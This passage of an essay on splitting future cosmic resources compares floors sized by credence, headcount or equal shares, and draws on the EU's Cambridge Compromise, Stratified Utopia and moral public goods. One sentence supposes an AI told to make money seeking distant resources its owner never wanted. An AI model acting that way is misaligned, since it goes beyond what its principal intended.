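| Proportionality | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Favourite theory | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal stakes | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nash bargaining from the lottery | 17.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

B and C still get everything they are assumed to need. But if C turns out to need three points, the bargain permanently leaves it with a third of what it needs, whereas a proportional floor would have been just enough. B and C also get nothing for the seven points they give up, which under Lloyd's theory they would own and could sell.

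The result also depends on whether the parties negotiate over issues together or separately. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between a utilitarian theory that gives most weight to the donation and a common-sense theory that gives most weight to not killing. If the theories bargain over both choices together, she lets the two die and spends the money on extinction risk, so each theory prevails on the choice it weights most. If they bargain over each choice separately, a coin toss decides each one. Similarly, if negotiators settled the floors before discussing the residual, they could miss a deal in which A accepted a smaller floor in exchange for a better claim on the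 residual.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt at first tentatively rejected bargaining, but in a later version, quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, they call it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to expected choiceworthiness. It seems safer to fix the floors first and let the value systems' representatives bargain afterwards, so that no system loses its floor because its representative is cautious.

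### How much is at stake for each system

Proportionality ignores how much is at stake according to each theory. Lloyd considers someone with 50% credence in each of two theories, who then replaces the second with an amplified version that ranks every option in the same order but on which every difference matters a hundred times as much. Under expected choiceworthiness, the second theory would now prevail much more often, but the proportional shares would stay at 50/50.

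Lloyd replies that there is no common scale for comparing the stakes of two theories. Take total utilitarianism and average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average happiness instead of the sum. Suppose a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, and the population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves. The change would then matter 12 billion times as much on the total view as on the average view, which seems absurd. Giving more weight to average happiness would fix this case but produce the opposite absurdity in others, such as when the population grows by a billion and average happiness falls by 0.1%.

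Many philosophers disagree, and the founder may not be able to use this reply consistently. The calculation that favoured a floor pool of 6.7% relied on a comparison of stakes, because it counted fully satisfying C as equal to fully satisfying A. If she used it, then when A's adherents ask for larger floors, she can't tell them that such comparisons are meaningless. She would have to defend the size of the pool another way, perhaps by appealing to abundance.

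If she does allow comparisons, the small floors are at risk. Suppose she divides the 20 points by expected choiceworthiness and again leaves the residual aside. D loses its point to A once satisfying A counts more than 10 times as much as satisfying D. For C the threshold is 30 times, and for B it is 60. A total utilitarian thinking about billions of galaxies could easily claim much higher ratios.

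But a rule that follows stakes can also let a theory with almost no credence decide the outcome. Szabo and colleagues illustrate this with a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room at −1 and the right room at −2. It has 1% credence in a theory of absolute duties, which scores the left room at −10,000 and the right room at −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the theory in which it has 99% credence favours the left. Floors sized this way would favour whichever adherents made the most extravagant claims about the stakes.

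Trade lets the stakes for each theory affect how resources are used, without a common scale for comparing them. Lloyd describes two theories that each control half of two successive budgets. One places the most value on a use for the first budget, and the other on a use for the second. If each spends its half of both budgets, both score 750 by their own measures. If they trade halves so that each controls all of the budget that matters more to it, both score 1,100. This wouldn't satisfy a total utilitarian who thinks A deserves a larger initial share, and a defender of proportional shares can answer only by denying that the theories' stakes can be compared.

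### Resources that cannot be divided

Some choices can't be divided in proportion to credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save two strangers is to push a man into the trolley's path. Someone with 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it must still either push him or not.

They offer two ways to extend their approach. The first is to give the theories' representatives a chance to make deals with one another, then hold a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals its credence. The second is to take the option most likely to win that lottery, which here means leaving the man alone. They don't choose between the two. One of them finds randomising plausible in this case, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

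The difficulty mostly disappears for distant resources. Lloyd proposes a separate lottery for each indivisible unit, so the shares approach the credences as the number of units grows. With 100 galaxies, D would have about a 0.6% chance of winning none, but with billions its share would be almost exactly 5%.

A city sacred to C is a harder case because there is only one. C's adherents would have a 15% chance of winning control of it in a lottery, and no chance if it always went to the value system with the best odds. They would do better to trade part of their floor for the city before any draw. A's adherents would probably accept, because one city is worth very little to them compared with even a single galaxy.

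### Whether splitting is only a habit

People often divide things evenly among whatever options they see, even when this makes little sense. Lloyd reports that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. The appeal of a 60/40 split might come from the same habit.

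Lloyd first answers that his intuition about the banker survives reflection better than any similar intuition about investments, but this will not persuade someone who lacks the intuition. He also argues that moral uncertainty differs from ordinary risk. A gambler who bets on a die many times will almost certainly do best by maximising expected winnings, because good and bad rolls average out. Moral errors don't average out in this way, because a theory that is wrong about one choice will be wrong about every similar choice. This argument suits the floor pool well, because the founder divides it once and can't make up for a mistake later. It weakens one argument for giving the whole pool to the most likely system, but doesn't show that shares should match credence exactly.

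Proportional floors don't directly reproduce the investors' mistake, because systems with the same total credence get the same total share however long the register is. This also removes the reward for splitting. But the habit could still affect the credences. If the founder reads down a list of four systems and starts from 25% each, her floors will reflect how somebody drew up the list.

### Systems with very little credence

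D's floor of one point equals what the example assumes it needs, but only because of the numbers chosen. With a pool of 20%, a system that needs one point gets enough only if the founder's credence in it is at least 5%. If her credence in D were 0.5%, its floor would be a tenth of a point. A larger pool couldn't solve this, because even if the pool held everything, D would get only half a point.

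A defender of proportionality can reply that this is how the rule should work. A rule that gave large shares to systems the founder thought almost certainly mistaken would have to take those shares from more plausible ones. The floor might also be a small fraction but a large amount. If there are 10¹⁸ stars within reach, 0.1% of them is 10¹⁵ stars, thousands of times the number in the Milky Way. That would be more than enough for D's adherents if they wanted a few thousand star systems in which to live by their own rules. It would be far too little if they needed 1% of everything.

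The founder could protect D with a flat minimum for every recognised system, but she couldn't justify that minimum by credence. She thinks D has a 0.5% chance of being correct, a hundredth of A's chance, and a flat minimum would give both systems the same guarantee.

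## Sizing floors by headcount, equally, or by a mixture

The founder could also size floors by how many people hold each value system, or make them equal for every recognised system, without asking how likely each system is to be correct. If the floor pool is 20 points, sizing by headcount gives A 1 point, B 12, C 6.8 and D 0.2, while equal floors give each system 5.

### The democratic case for headcount

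Headcount treats people as equals whatever they believe, because everyone adds the same amount to some system's floor. An adherent of C doesn't have to persuade the founder or a panel of experts that the tradition is true. Outsiders can also check a count of adherents more easily than somebody's credences. This makes headcount attractive if the main aim is a division that living people will accept and defend.

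Bostrom and colleagues give a related reason for spreading influence widely. They suggest that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. They conclude that individuals should keep a decent degree of control over their own lives and immediate circumstances. Headcount floors only partly achieve this, because the points go to value systems, not to individuals. Someone who belongs to B but dislikes its leaders may have no say in how B uses its 12 points.

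*Splitting the Sun Equally* avoids this problem by giving shares to people directly. Each of 9 billion people would own one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy output and set a price for renting it out. Anyone whose solar panels collected more than their own share would have to rent the difference, and a central database would match them with the cheapest slice available. The paper compares the resulting income to the payments Alaskans receive from oil.

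If everybody put their slice behind their own value system, the totals would match the headcount shares. People could also divide their slices between several causes, and nobody would need a register of value systems. But no value system would have a guaranteed minimum. Most of C's adherents might want their tradition to keep its holy places and still rent their slices to the highest bidder, each assuming that the others would provide for the tradition. The essay also mentions that solar companies could pressure people to rent out their slices by making discounted rentals a condition of employment.

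### What a headcount leaves out

Most people hold several values at once. Suppose C's adherents care as much about flourishing human societies as about their tradition. If the census records only one main allegiance per person, C has 34% of all adherents and a floor of 6.8 points. If it splits each of these people evenly between B and C, C falls to 17% and 3.4 points, while B rises to 77% and 15.4 points, even though nobody's values have changed. The founder could let people decide how to divide their own count, but then each system's leaders would have a reason to tell their followers to report undivided loyalty.

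The count also omits people who don't exist yet, although the division will affect them most. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable stars could support around 10³⁵ human lives over the rest of the universe's lifespan. About 10¹⁰ people are alive now, so today's adherents would be roughly one in 10²⁵ of everyone affected.

The founder can't simply add future people to the count, because the division will influence what they believe. If B receives most of the floor pool and builds societies that raise children in its outlook, many future people will adhere to B. Any forecast of future headcounts would therefore depend partly on the founder's own decision.

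These omissions especially disadvantage A, whose adherents want to benefit enormous numbers of future beings, none of whom count as adherents. Advocates for animals could make the same complaint, because a headcount measures how many people hold a view, not how many beings it is meant to help.

### Copied digital minds

Counting becomes harder still if software can have a mind that matters morally. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that copying such a mind takes only computer hardware, so population changes that take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. Digital minds would then be an enormous majority, and ordinary democratic principles would give them political control. An equal basic income would have to fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the much smaller amount that keeps a digital mind running.

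In the running example, D starts with 1% of all adherents. Suppose it doubles its membership seven times by copying digital minds while the other systems stay the same size. D then has 128 members for every 99 in the other three systems combined. Its floor rises from 0.2 points to 11.3, while B's falls from 12 to 5.3. *Splitting the Sun Equally* raises a similar worry about shares for individuals. One person could buy computing power, run a million copies of themself, manipulate the market in slices of sunlight, and then archive all but one copy.

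Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules people would accept if humans could reproduce this easily, for example if anyone could pour garden waste into a machine and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably restrict reproduction, perhaps by issuing permits or by requiring parents to post a bond that covered the child's needs. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, a constitution might make them share their voting power with the copies, so that nobody could win an election by paying for "voting-clones". A headcount with this rule would leave D at 1% and 0.2 points no matter how many copies it made.

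Sharing a vote works well for exact duplicates but less well for new minds with views of their own. If a company created a million different minds that had to share one person's vote, each would count for almost nothing because of how it was made. This fits badly with a principle Shulman and Bostrom discuss, that beings who differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status. The founder could count only copies that had come to differ from the original, but D's leaders could then vary the copies' taste in music to get them counted, while keeping their values the same.

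She could also take a single census before anyone can make such minds. This would prevent manipulation by copying, but it would exclude every later mind, human or digital. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar privileges to justify oppressing many human groups.

They also describe a compromise that doesn't require a headcount. Humans get 0.01% of resources, and digital minds that are extremely efficient at turning resources into wellbeing get the rest. As in the split between common-sense values and total utilitarianism, each side gets most of what it wants. The human share would stay the same however many digital minds there were, as a floor should.

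### Equal floors and what a system can count on

With equal floors, extra adherents don't change the size of a system's floor, and neither does the founder's opinion of the system once it is on the register. D gets 5 points, the same as A.

One argument for this comes from fair division. In *Dividing a Commons under Tight Guarantees*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2024) study how to share the output of a common resource when one participant's characteristics affect what is left for the others. They look for a *lower guarantee*, the least that a participant with given characteristics can receive, whatever the others are like. The guarantee is *tight* if raising it for any kind of participant would, in some possible case, promise more than there is to share.

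Applying this to the floor pool leads to equal shares. Suppose the founder promises 6 points to any system like D, whichever other systems are on the register. If all four systems turn out to be like D, she owes 24 points and has only 20. The most she can safely promise is a quarter of the pool, or 5 points, which is what each system gets under equal floors.

The same approach can handle an object that nobody can divide, such as a holy city. Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that the only tight lower guarantee for such an object gives each of n participants at least 1/n of what it is worth to them, with payments to those who don't get it. If C would give up 4 points for the city, B would give up 2, and A and D would give up nothing, C should end up at least 1 point better off and B at least half a point.

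C gets the city because it values the city most, and it compensates the others. The amount depends on a reference price that the founder has to choose. Under a simple rule from the paper, if the price is 2 points, C gives the others half a point each and comes out 2.5 points ahead. If the price is 4 points, C gives them a point each, and all four systems gain equally.

This calculation assumes that points are equally useful to everyone. They wouldn't be if C needed only 1 of its 5 points for everything else, because it would lose nothing by giving up the other 4. An extra half point would also be useless to B if its floor already satisfied it. Only A would be sure to benefit from the transfer.

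Bargaining theory has a related condition called *midpoint domination*, which requires an agreement to give each party at least the average of what it would get if each party in turn got its way. With four systems, this is like a lottery in which each has a 25% chance of controlling the whole 20-point floor pool. A values points linearly, so that chance is worth 5 points to it. If C needs only 1 point, the same chance is worth a quarter of a point to it.

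Equal floors meet this condition in the running example, but so do other divisions, such as 17 points for A and 1 for each of the other systems. That division is also the Nash bargaining result if all four have equal bargaining power and start from nothing. Midpoint domination therefore supports a minimum for everyone without requiring equal floors. Equal floors can even violate the condition, because a system that could do nothing with fewer than 10 points would prefer a 25% chance of 20 points to a guaranteed 5.

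Both arguments also assume that the parties are equals. Bogomolnaia and Moulin assume equal treatment of participants with the same characteristics, and midpoint domination gives every party's preferred outcome the same weight. Neither argument shows why the parties should be value systems instead of people, or how many value systems there are.

That number can depend on trivial choices. Suppose C's adherents in two regions keep different holy days, and an official registers them as two traditions. The list now has five entries, each with a floor of 4 points, so C's adherents have 8 points instead of 5 and every other system has lost one. Under the credence rule, the two halves would divide C's 3 points. Equal floors therefore favour traditions that have split over those that stayed united, even if nobody is trying to collect extra floors.

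### Half equal and half by credence

A mixture can keep part of each rule. Suppose the founder divides 10 points equally, giving each system 2.5, and the other 10 by credence, adding 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The floors are then 7.5 points for A, 5.5 for B, 4 for C and 3 for D. A's floor is two and a half times D's, compared with ten times under the credence rule. If the founder's credence in D fell to 0.5%, D's floor would still be 2.55 points, instead of the 0.1 it would get by credence alone.

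The best rule depends on how much the saturating systems need. The next table shows the correct system's expected satisfaction if B, C and D each need 1, 3 or 5 points. It excludes the residual and, as before, counts full satisfaction of each system as equally important.

| Rule | Need of 1 point | Need of 3 points | Need of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 55.0% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Headcount | 46.5% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
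| Equal | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Half equal, half credence | 53.8% | 53.8% | 48.8% |

Credence does best if 1 point is enough, the mixture if the systems need 3, and equality if they need 5. A founder who had no idea how many points they need might prefer equal floors, because they never do much worse than the best rule here. The mixture's main advantage is that it depends less than equality does on how she counts systems. Registering C as two traditions raises its adherents' total by 3 points under equality but by only 1.5 under the mixture.

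She can set aside less than half the pool for equal floors. If 1 point is enough for each saturating system, four equal floors of 1 point use a fifth of the pool. Dividing the other 16 points by credence then gives total floors of 9, 5.8, 3.4 and 1.8. But if the register had 20 systems, a base of 1 point each would leave nothing to divide by credence.

### The Cambridge Compromise

The European Union faces a similar choice when it divides seats in the European Parliament between large and small countries. EU law requires *degressive proportionality*, which broadly means that larger member states get more seats but fewer per person. *Degressive Representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019–2024* (Pukelsheim and Grimmett, 2018) describes this as the more populous states agreeing to accept too few seats so that smaller states are better represented.

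In January 2011, a group made up mostly of mathematicians met in Cambridge to find a formula that would replace political bargaining over seats in the European Parliament. The official note *The Allocation Between the EU Member States of the Seats* (Grimmett, Laslier and colleagues, 2011) sets out their recommendation, the Cambridge Compromise. Each state would get 5 seats plus a number proportional to its population, with fractions rounded up and a maximum of 96 seats per state.

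For the 27 member states of the time and a Parliament of 751 seats, this came to one extra seat for every 819,000 people or part of that number. The results for three countries show how the formula works:

| Country | Population | Base seats | Seats for population, before rounding | Final seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 81,802,257 | 5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| France | 64,714,074 | 5 | 79.02 | 85 |
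| Malta | 412,970 | 5 | 0.5 | 6 |

Germany had about 198 times Malta's population but would get only 16 times as many seats. The base used 135 of the 751 seats, or 18%, so most of the allocation still depended on population. The *Report on Constituency Delineation and Seat Allocation* calls the base stage "extremely degressive" because it ignores population.

Grimmett and colleagues note that the formula can reflect both the equality of states in international law and the equality of citizens in a democracy, two principles in the EU treaties. Pukelsheim (2024), in *Composition of the European Parliament*, summarises them as "one state, one vote" and "one person, one vote".

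The closest equivalent for value systems would therefore combine equality with headcount. Dividing half the pool equally and half by headcount would give A 3 points, B 8.5, C 5.9 and D 2.6. A founder who divides the second half by credence instead of headcount gives up the democratic justification and relies on the case for proportionality under moral uncertainty.

The mathematicians considered dividing all seats by population and then raising any state with fewer than 6 seats to 6. They rejected this partly because many states would end up at exactly the minimum. The same thing happens with floors. If the founder divides by credence but guarantees everyone 3 points, A gets 8.75, B gets 5.25, and C and D get 3 each, even though C has three times D's credence. Under the half-and-half mixture, D also gets 3 points, but C gets 4.

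As membership grows, a fixed total for floors has to be divided among more members. Grimmett and colleagues discussed limiting minimum allocations to 25% of all seats, which would make the minimum 6 seats with 27 to 31 member states but 5 with 32 to 37. The EU treaties set the minimum at 6, so lowering it would require a treaty change, which the member states could agree to. The founder can't lower a floor later because floors are permanent, so she would have to keep part of the equal half for future entrants or give them floors out of the residual.

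Existing members may also resist losing what they have. The 2011 formula would have raised France from 74 seats to 85 but reduced Hungary, Portugal and the Czech Republic from 22 each to 18. *A 700-Seat No-Loss Composition for the 2019 European Parliament* (Grimmett, Pukelsheim and colleagues, 2017) later proposed a version in which no state would lose seats. It kept the base of 5 and added a seat for every 890,000 citizens or part of that number, with exceptions where a state needed more to avoid a loss. The founder faces less of this resistance if she sets the rule before anybody holds a floor.

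### Reserved places in orbit

Satellite orbits offer an example of entitlements reserved for parties that cannot yet use them. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, lets states claim much of the available capacity in the order they apply. This favours countries that already have a space industry, so in 1988 the union's members also adopted a plan that reserves some capacity in geostationary orbit for every member state. Many developing countries had no satellite and left their entitlements unused for decades.

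A small movement like D might be in the same position for much longer. Its adherents could own 3% of all resources but have no way to reach them. If the founder cancelled unused floors, she would reward whoever could build probes fastest, which is what the guarantee is meant to prevent. She could instead let D lease its floor to another system, as long as D could take the resources back in usable condition.

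### What people choose as a fair compromise

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) showed adults in the United States three proposals that would benefit three groups by different amounts, and asked which was the best compromise. The study focused on cases where two formulas recommend different proposals. The *utilitarian sum* adds up the benefits to each group. The *Nash product*, the formula behind the Nash bargaining solution, multiplies them, so a proposal scores badly if any group gains almost nothing.

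In one scenario, each group had 33 people, and the proposals would reduce the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal, while the product favours the third. When the two formulas favoured different proposals and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum. When participants also saw charts, 145 to 165 responses matched the product and 24 to 38 matched the sum. Participants weren't typical of the public, since only about a fifth of applicants passed the qualifying test on reading the charts.

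The groups were all the same size, so the experiment can't show whether people would give larger groups more. Moore and colleagues suggest varying group sizes in future work. The product formula doesn't settle how to size floors either, because the result depends on the weights used. If every system valued points linearly, equal weights would produce equal floors, while weights based on headcount or credence would produce floors sized by headcount or credence.

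The responses suggest that people dislike a compromise that leaves one of several equal groups with almost nothing, but they might feel differently about D, which has a sixtieth as many adherents as B. Someone who thinks D should still have a secure minimum has a reason to include an equal part, while someone who thinks its size justifies 0.2 points should prefer headcount.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | What it protects |
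|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Systems that the founder thinks likely to be correct |
| Headcount | 1 | 12 | 6.8 | 0.2 | The equal standing of people alive at the time of the count |
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Any registered system, however unpopular or unlikely to be correct |
| Half equal, half credence | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 3 | A minimum for small systems, with more for likelier ones |

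## Checking whether a small floor satisfies a value system

Under the four rules in the last table, A's floor ranges from 1 to 10 points and D's from 0.2 to 5. Whether any of these amounts is enough depends on how a system's satisfaction grows with its resources. The calculations so far are based on a guess that B, C and D each need a fixed number of points.

### What 1% is worth on four curves

Suppose there are 10²⁰ units of resources, one for each star in the higher estimate by Bostrom and colleagues. A floor of 1% is 10¹⁸ units. The table compares four ways satisfaction could grow with the number of units, x. Getting all the units counts as 100% satisfaction.

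| Curve | Satisfaction grows with | Floor of one millionth | Floor of 1% | Sure share worth as much as an even chance of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | 0.0001% | 1% | 50% |
| Square-root | √x | 0.1% | 10% | 25% |
| Logarithmic | log x | 70% | 90% | One ten-billionth |
| Saturating at about a billionth | x/(x + 10¹¹) | 99.9% | 99.99999% | One billionth |

On the square-root curve, a floor of one hundredth of the resources gives a tenth of full satisfaction. On the logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of satisfaction. It takes 20 such increases to go from a single unit to the whole universe and 18 to reach the floor, so the floor gives 90% of full satisfaction. The saturating curve reaches half of full satisfaction at 10¹¹ units, roughly the number of stars in a large galaxy, and soon flattens out.

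The 90% figure depends on treating a single star as worth nothing. If a logarithmic system's adherents instead saw a single galaxy as worth nothing, the universe would be nine steps above zero and the floor seven, so the floor would be worth only 78% as much as the whole universe.

The founder can't observe these curves, and adherents might exaggerate how much they need. But she could offer them a choice between a sure 1% and a 1% chance of everything. If their values are linear in resources, they should be indifferent. If they refuse the gamble, a small floor is probably worth more to them than they admit.

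### When a linear system would accept a small floor

If a value system is linear in resources, a guaranteed 1% is worth no more to its adherents than a 1% chance of everything. They would therefore agree to a small floor only if they expected to get less, on average, without it.

Suppose A receives 1 point, as it does under the headcount rule, and its adherents think they would have a 10% chance of controlling everything without the scheme. The floor alone is worth a tenth as much to them as that chance. For the scheme to match it, they would need to expect at least 11.25% of the 80-point residual, since 1 + 0.1125 × 80 = 10. If they thought their chance without the scheme was only 0.5%, the floor alone would double their prospects. So adherents of linear systems are most likely to welcome small floors when their prospects without the scheme are weakest.

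### The 99-to-1 split

A small floor looks much better when it goes to a saturating system and a linear system gets nearly everything else. *Stratified Utopia* argues that a 99-to-1 split is fair because each side gets about 99% of what it could have had. It describes shells around the Earth, with familiar human life in the inner ones and stranger uses of matter further out. Part of the appeal is that nobody looking at this future would have to mourn something they loved.

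In the essay's formula, one side counts nearby resources a hundred times as heavily as distant ones, and the other side does the reverse. If they divide both kinds equally, each side scores 50.5 out of a possible 101. If each side instead takes all of the kind it values more, each scores 100.

The founder also has to check what a floor contains. Under the formula, if the side that cares about nearby resources received 1% of each kind, it would score only 1.01, or 1% of its maximum. C could have the same problem, because three points' worth of average galaxies would include none of its holy places. Its floor has to begin with those places, even if they are a negligible fraction of the total.

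*Stratified Utopia* also favors dividing resources by place rather than by era. If all resources went to ordinary human values for a million years and to other values afterwards, the descendants of the people living near Earth would eventually be evicted. This supports making floors permanent.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise between humans and digital minds in which humans get 0.01% of resources. They suggest that humans might find this at least 90% as desirable as having everything, because the economy would be so much larger than today's. They think the bargain would be harder to keep than to describe, since the stronger party could later break it at the weaker one's expense.

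The author of *Stratified Utopia* gives the whole arrangement only about a 5% chance of coming about. This comes from multiplying four rough guesses:

- a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most;
- a 50% chance that both kinds of values have comparable influence;
- a 45% chance that they still want different resources when the division happens;
- a 30% chance that the division lasts.

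A founder with enough power could arrange the first two conditions herself, but the other two would leave her with only about a 14% chance, if the guesses are right.

### Why a small floor might stop being enough

Values that saturate today might become linear after people reflect on them. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that people who learned more physics might stop seeing anything special about "here" and "now", while people who spent time with AIs might come to care about many more kinds of minds. Someone could also tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI would then seek distant resources that its owner never wanted. But commitments to particular places can't scale, and people who want to protect their families might refuse any reflection that could weaken that wish.

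Wealth could have the same effect even if nobody changes their mind. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) points out that very rich people would quickly satisfy any wishes with diminishing returns, so any linear wishes they had would determine most of their spending. These wishes needn't be altruistic: examples in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* include wanting 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and wanting to collect galaxies for their own sake.

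Suppose C's adherents give a weight of w to something they value linearly, such as the number of lives lived in their tradition, and the rest to holy places. A 1% floor that includes those places gives them (1 − w) + 0.01w of what they want. This is 99% if w is 1%, but 50.5% if w is 50% and 10.9% if w is 90%. Even if w is 1%, they would negotiate like a linear system once the places were safe, because they would value everything they still wanted linearly. The founder should therefore try to get agreement on C's floor before its adherents become rich.

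Forethought gives another reason why values might be close to linear, which could apply even to a logarithmic system. If a value system cares about the total amount of good in the universe, and most of that good is far beyond human reach, then everything humans control adds only a tiny amount to a huge total. Almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range. For example, suppose the universe already contains 10³⁰ units of good and satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the total. Adding 10¹⁸ units then increases satisfaction by almost exactly 1% as much as adding 10²⁰, so the 90% in the table falls to 1%. The argument doesn't apply to people who care only about how their own communities fare.

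Some values depend on rank. A person who wants more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival gets nothing from a 1% floor if the rival has 2%, and no division can put both of them ahead. *Stratified Utopia* replies that status usually depends on the price of what people own, not its mass, so rivals would compete for scarce places near Earth instead of cheap, distant galaxies. They would also have a reason to call off a contest that wastes resources on both sides. The point about price does little to help B and C, because they need the places near Earth.

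Alien civilisations might also leave humans with less to divide. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humans meet expanding aliens after 200 million to 2 billion years and end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. At 10¹¹ stars per galaxy, the lower figure is 10¹⁶ stars, a ten-thousandth of the total assumed above. A 1% floor would then contain 10¹⁴ stars and still give adherents of the saturating system in the table 99.9% of what they want. But if B needed 10¹⁸ stars, 1% of the original total, even all of the smaller total would be far too little. The founder should therefore ask adherents of saturating systems to state what they need as an absolute amount as well as a percentage.

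### Several linear systems

The 99-to-1 split works because only one side wants the 99%. Suppose D also turns out to be linear and wants as much wisdom in the universe as possible, while A wants as much happiness as possible. If B and C each take one point, 98 are left. No matter how A and D divide them, their satisfaction adds up to 98%, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. Ten linear systems sharing those points equally would get 9.8% each, whereas ten saturating systems could all be almost fully satisfied with one point each.

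There might also be more linear systems than the register shows. Forethought describes two people who both accept classical utilitarianism but disagree about which experiences are best, or which kinds of brain or computer produce the most happiness for a given amount of resources. If each filled a galaxy with their preferred minds, each might see almost no value in the other's galaxy. Similarly, A's adherents agree on a formula but could still have several incompatible plans for using A's share.

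### What trade adds

Trade helps most when people want different things. Forethought expects several such differences to survive in a technologically advanced society. Some groups might want rocky planets at the right temperature for life, some might prefer resources close to home, and some might want to use what they have sooner. Groups could also differ in their attitudes to risk, so a cautious one might swap a distant galaxy that aliens may already occupy for a smaller but safer holding. AI could make such deals easier by negotiating at very low cost and enforcing contracts.

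Two linear systems that care equally about all times and places have few of these differences to exploit. They need a *hybrid good*, a use of resources that serves both well. For example, A and D could jointly create beings who are very happy and very wise.

Suppose A and D have equal shares, and each would get 50% of its maximum value by acting alone. If they put everything into a hybrid good, both gain only if each side considers it more than 50% as good as its own ideal use of the same resources. Even a perfect hybrid would only double what each gets. Unequal shares make agreement harder. If A has 10 points and D has 1, A controls 91% of their combined resources, so A gains only if the hybrid is more than 91% as good as its ideal. D would accept a hybrid that was 10% as good as its own ideal.

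Forethought doubts that such good hybrids will be common, because the best use of resources on each linear view is likely to be very specific. Similar views can even be harder to combine than different ones. In one example, Annie and Bob both value worship but want people to worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob could each probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with each other, because both think nobody can worship two gods at once.

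Adding partners raises the possible gain but makes the hybrid harder to find. A hundredfold gain would require a good that was nearly ideal under a hundred different value systems.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought's 2026 essay suggests a different kind of trade, in which people could pay for a *moral public good* instead of looking for something nearly ideal for everyone. A moral public good is something that many of them want to exist for moral reasons, even if they never benefit from it personally, such as an end to factory farming.

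Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it to run simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or to create flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Each person gets 1,000 units of value from a galaxy of their own simulations and one unit from any galaxy of flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, they all choose the simulations and get 1,000 units each. If they all agree to create civilisations, each gets one unit from every galaxy, or 1,000,000 units. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, even though their preferences are linear.

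For the deal to work, the number of participants must exceed the ratio between the two values. In another example from the essay, 10 billion people share $100 trillion, and each values self-simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good. They also want ordinary comforts, with diminishing returns. If they act separately, each spends $400 on comforts and $9,600 on simulations. If they coordinate, the group gives $10 billion to the shared good for every dollar each person gives, so each spends $100 on comforts and $9,900 on the shared good. A dictator with all the money would spend nothing on the shared good, because nobody else could match the contribution.

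The floor scheme would be unlikely to produce gains this large because there are only four systems on the register. If they pool their floors of 10, 6, 3 and 1 points, A gives up 10 points of its preferred use for 20 points of a shared one. This is worthwhile for A only if it values the shared use at least half as much as its own. D gives up one point for the same 20, so it needs to value the shared use only a twentieth as much as its own. Much larger gains might be possible within B if its millions of adherents each controlled part of its floor.

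Even when everybody would gain, each person would rather let the others contribute. People could sign an *assurance contract*, which takes effect only if enough of them sign. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses, but if 90% is enough, each person can hope that it will succeed without them.

Forethought calculated the chance that a contract succeeds when 90% of people must sign and everyone decides independently. With 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own projects, the chance is about 33%. With 100 million people, it is 99% if they value the shared good 0.1% as much, but 0.001% if they value it 0.001% as much. In this last case, each person would still gain about $900 worth of value by their own standards in return for $1 if the contract succeeded.

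More advanced technology might make free-riding worse. If people expect somebody to organise a contract to fund a shared good, they could alter their own minds to stop valuing it, and the organiser would have no reason to include them. Since everyone has the same incentive, the good might never get any funding. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people for shared goods. The founder could copy this by attaching a levy to every floor, but some of the money would come from value systems that don't value the good, and their guaranteed minimum would be smaller than the stated floor.

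Another possible way to avoid free-riding is *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the idea that people's choices are evidence about what similar agents far away will choose, even if neither can influence the other. If people fund the shared good, they can expect many of those agents to fund it too, but they can't expect this if they keep their own money. This only works for people who accept the underlying decision theory and think their choices are closely enough correlated with those of distant agents.

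Whether coordination increases funding for shared goods depends on people's preferences. Some people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on moral causes, so they give the same amount even when coordination lets each unit of spending achieve more. According to Forethought, this fits how people behave today, since donors rarely give a much larger share of their income when they learn that a charity is more effective than they thought. In other cases, dividing resources among more owners reduces spending on the shared good, because each additional owner satisfies personal wants first.

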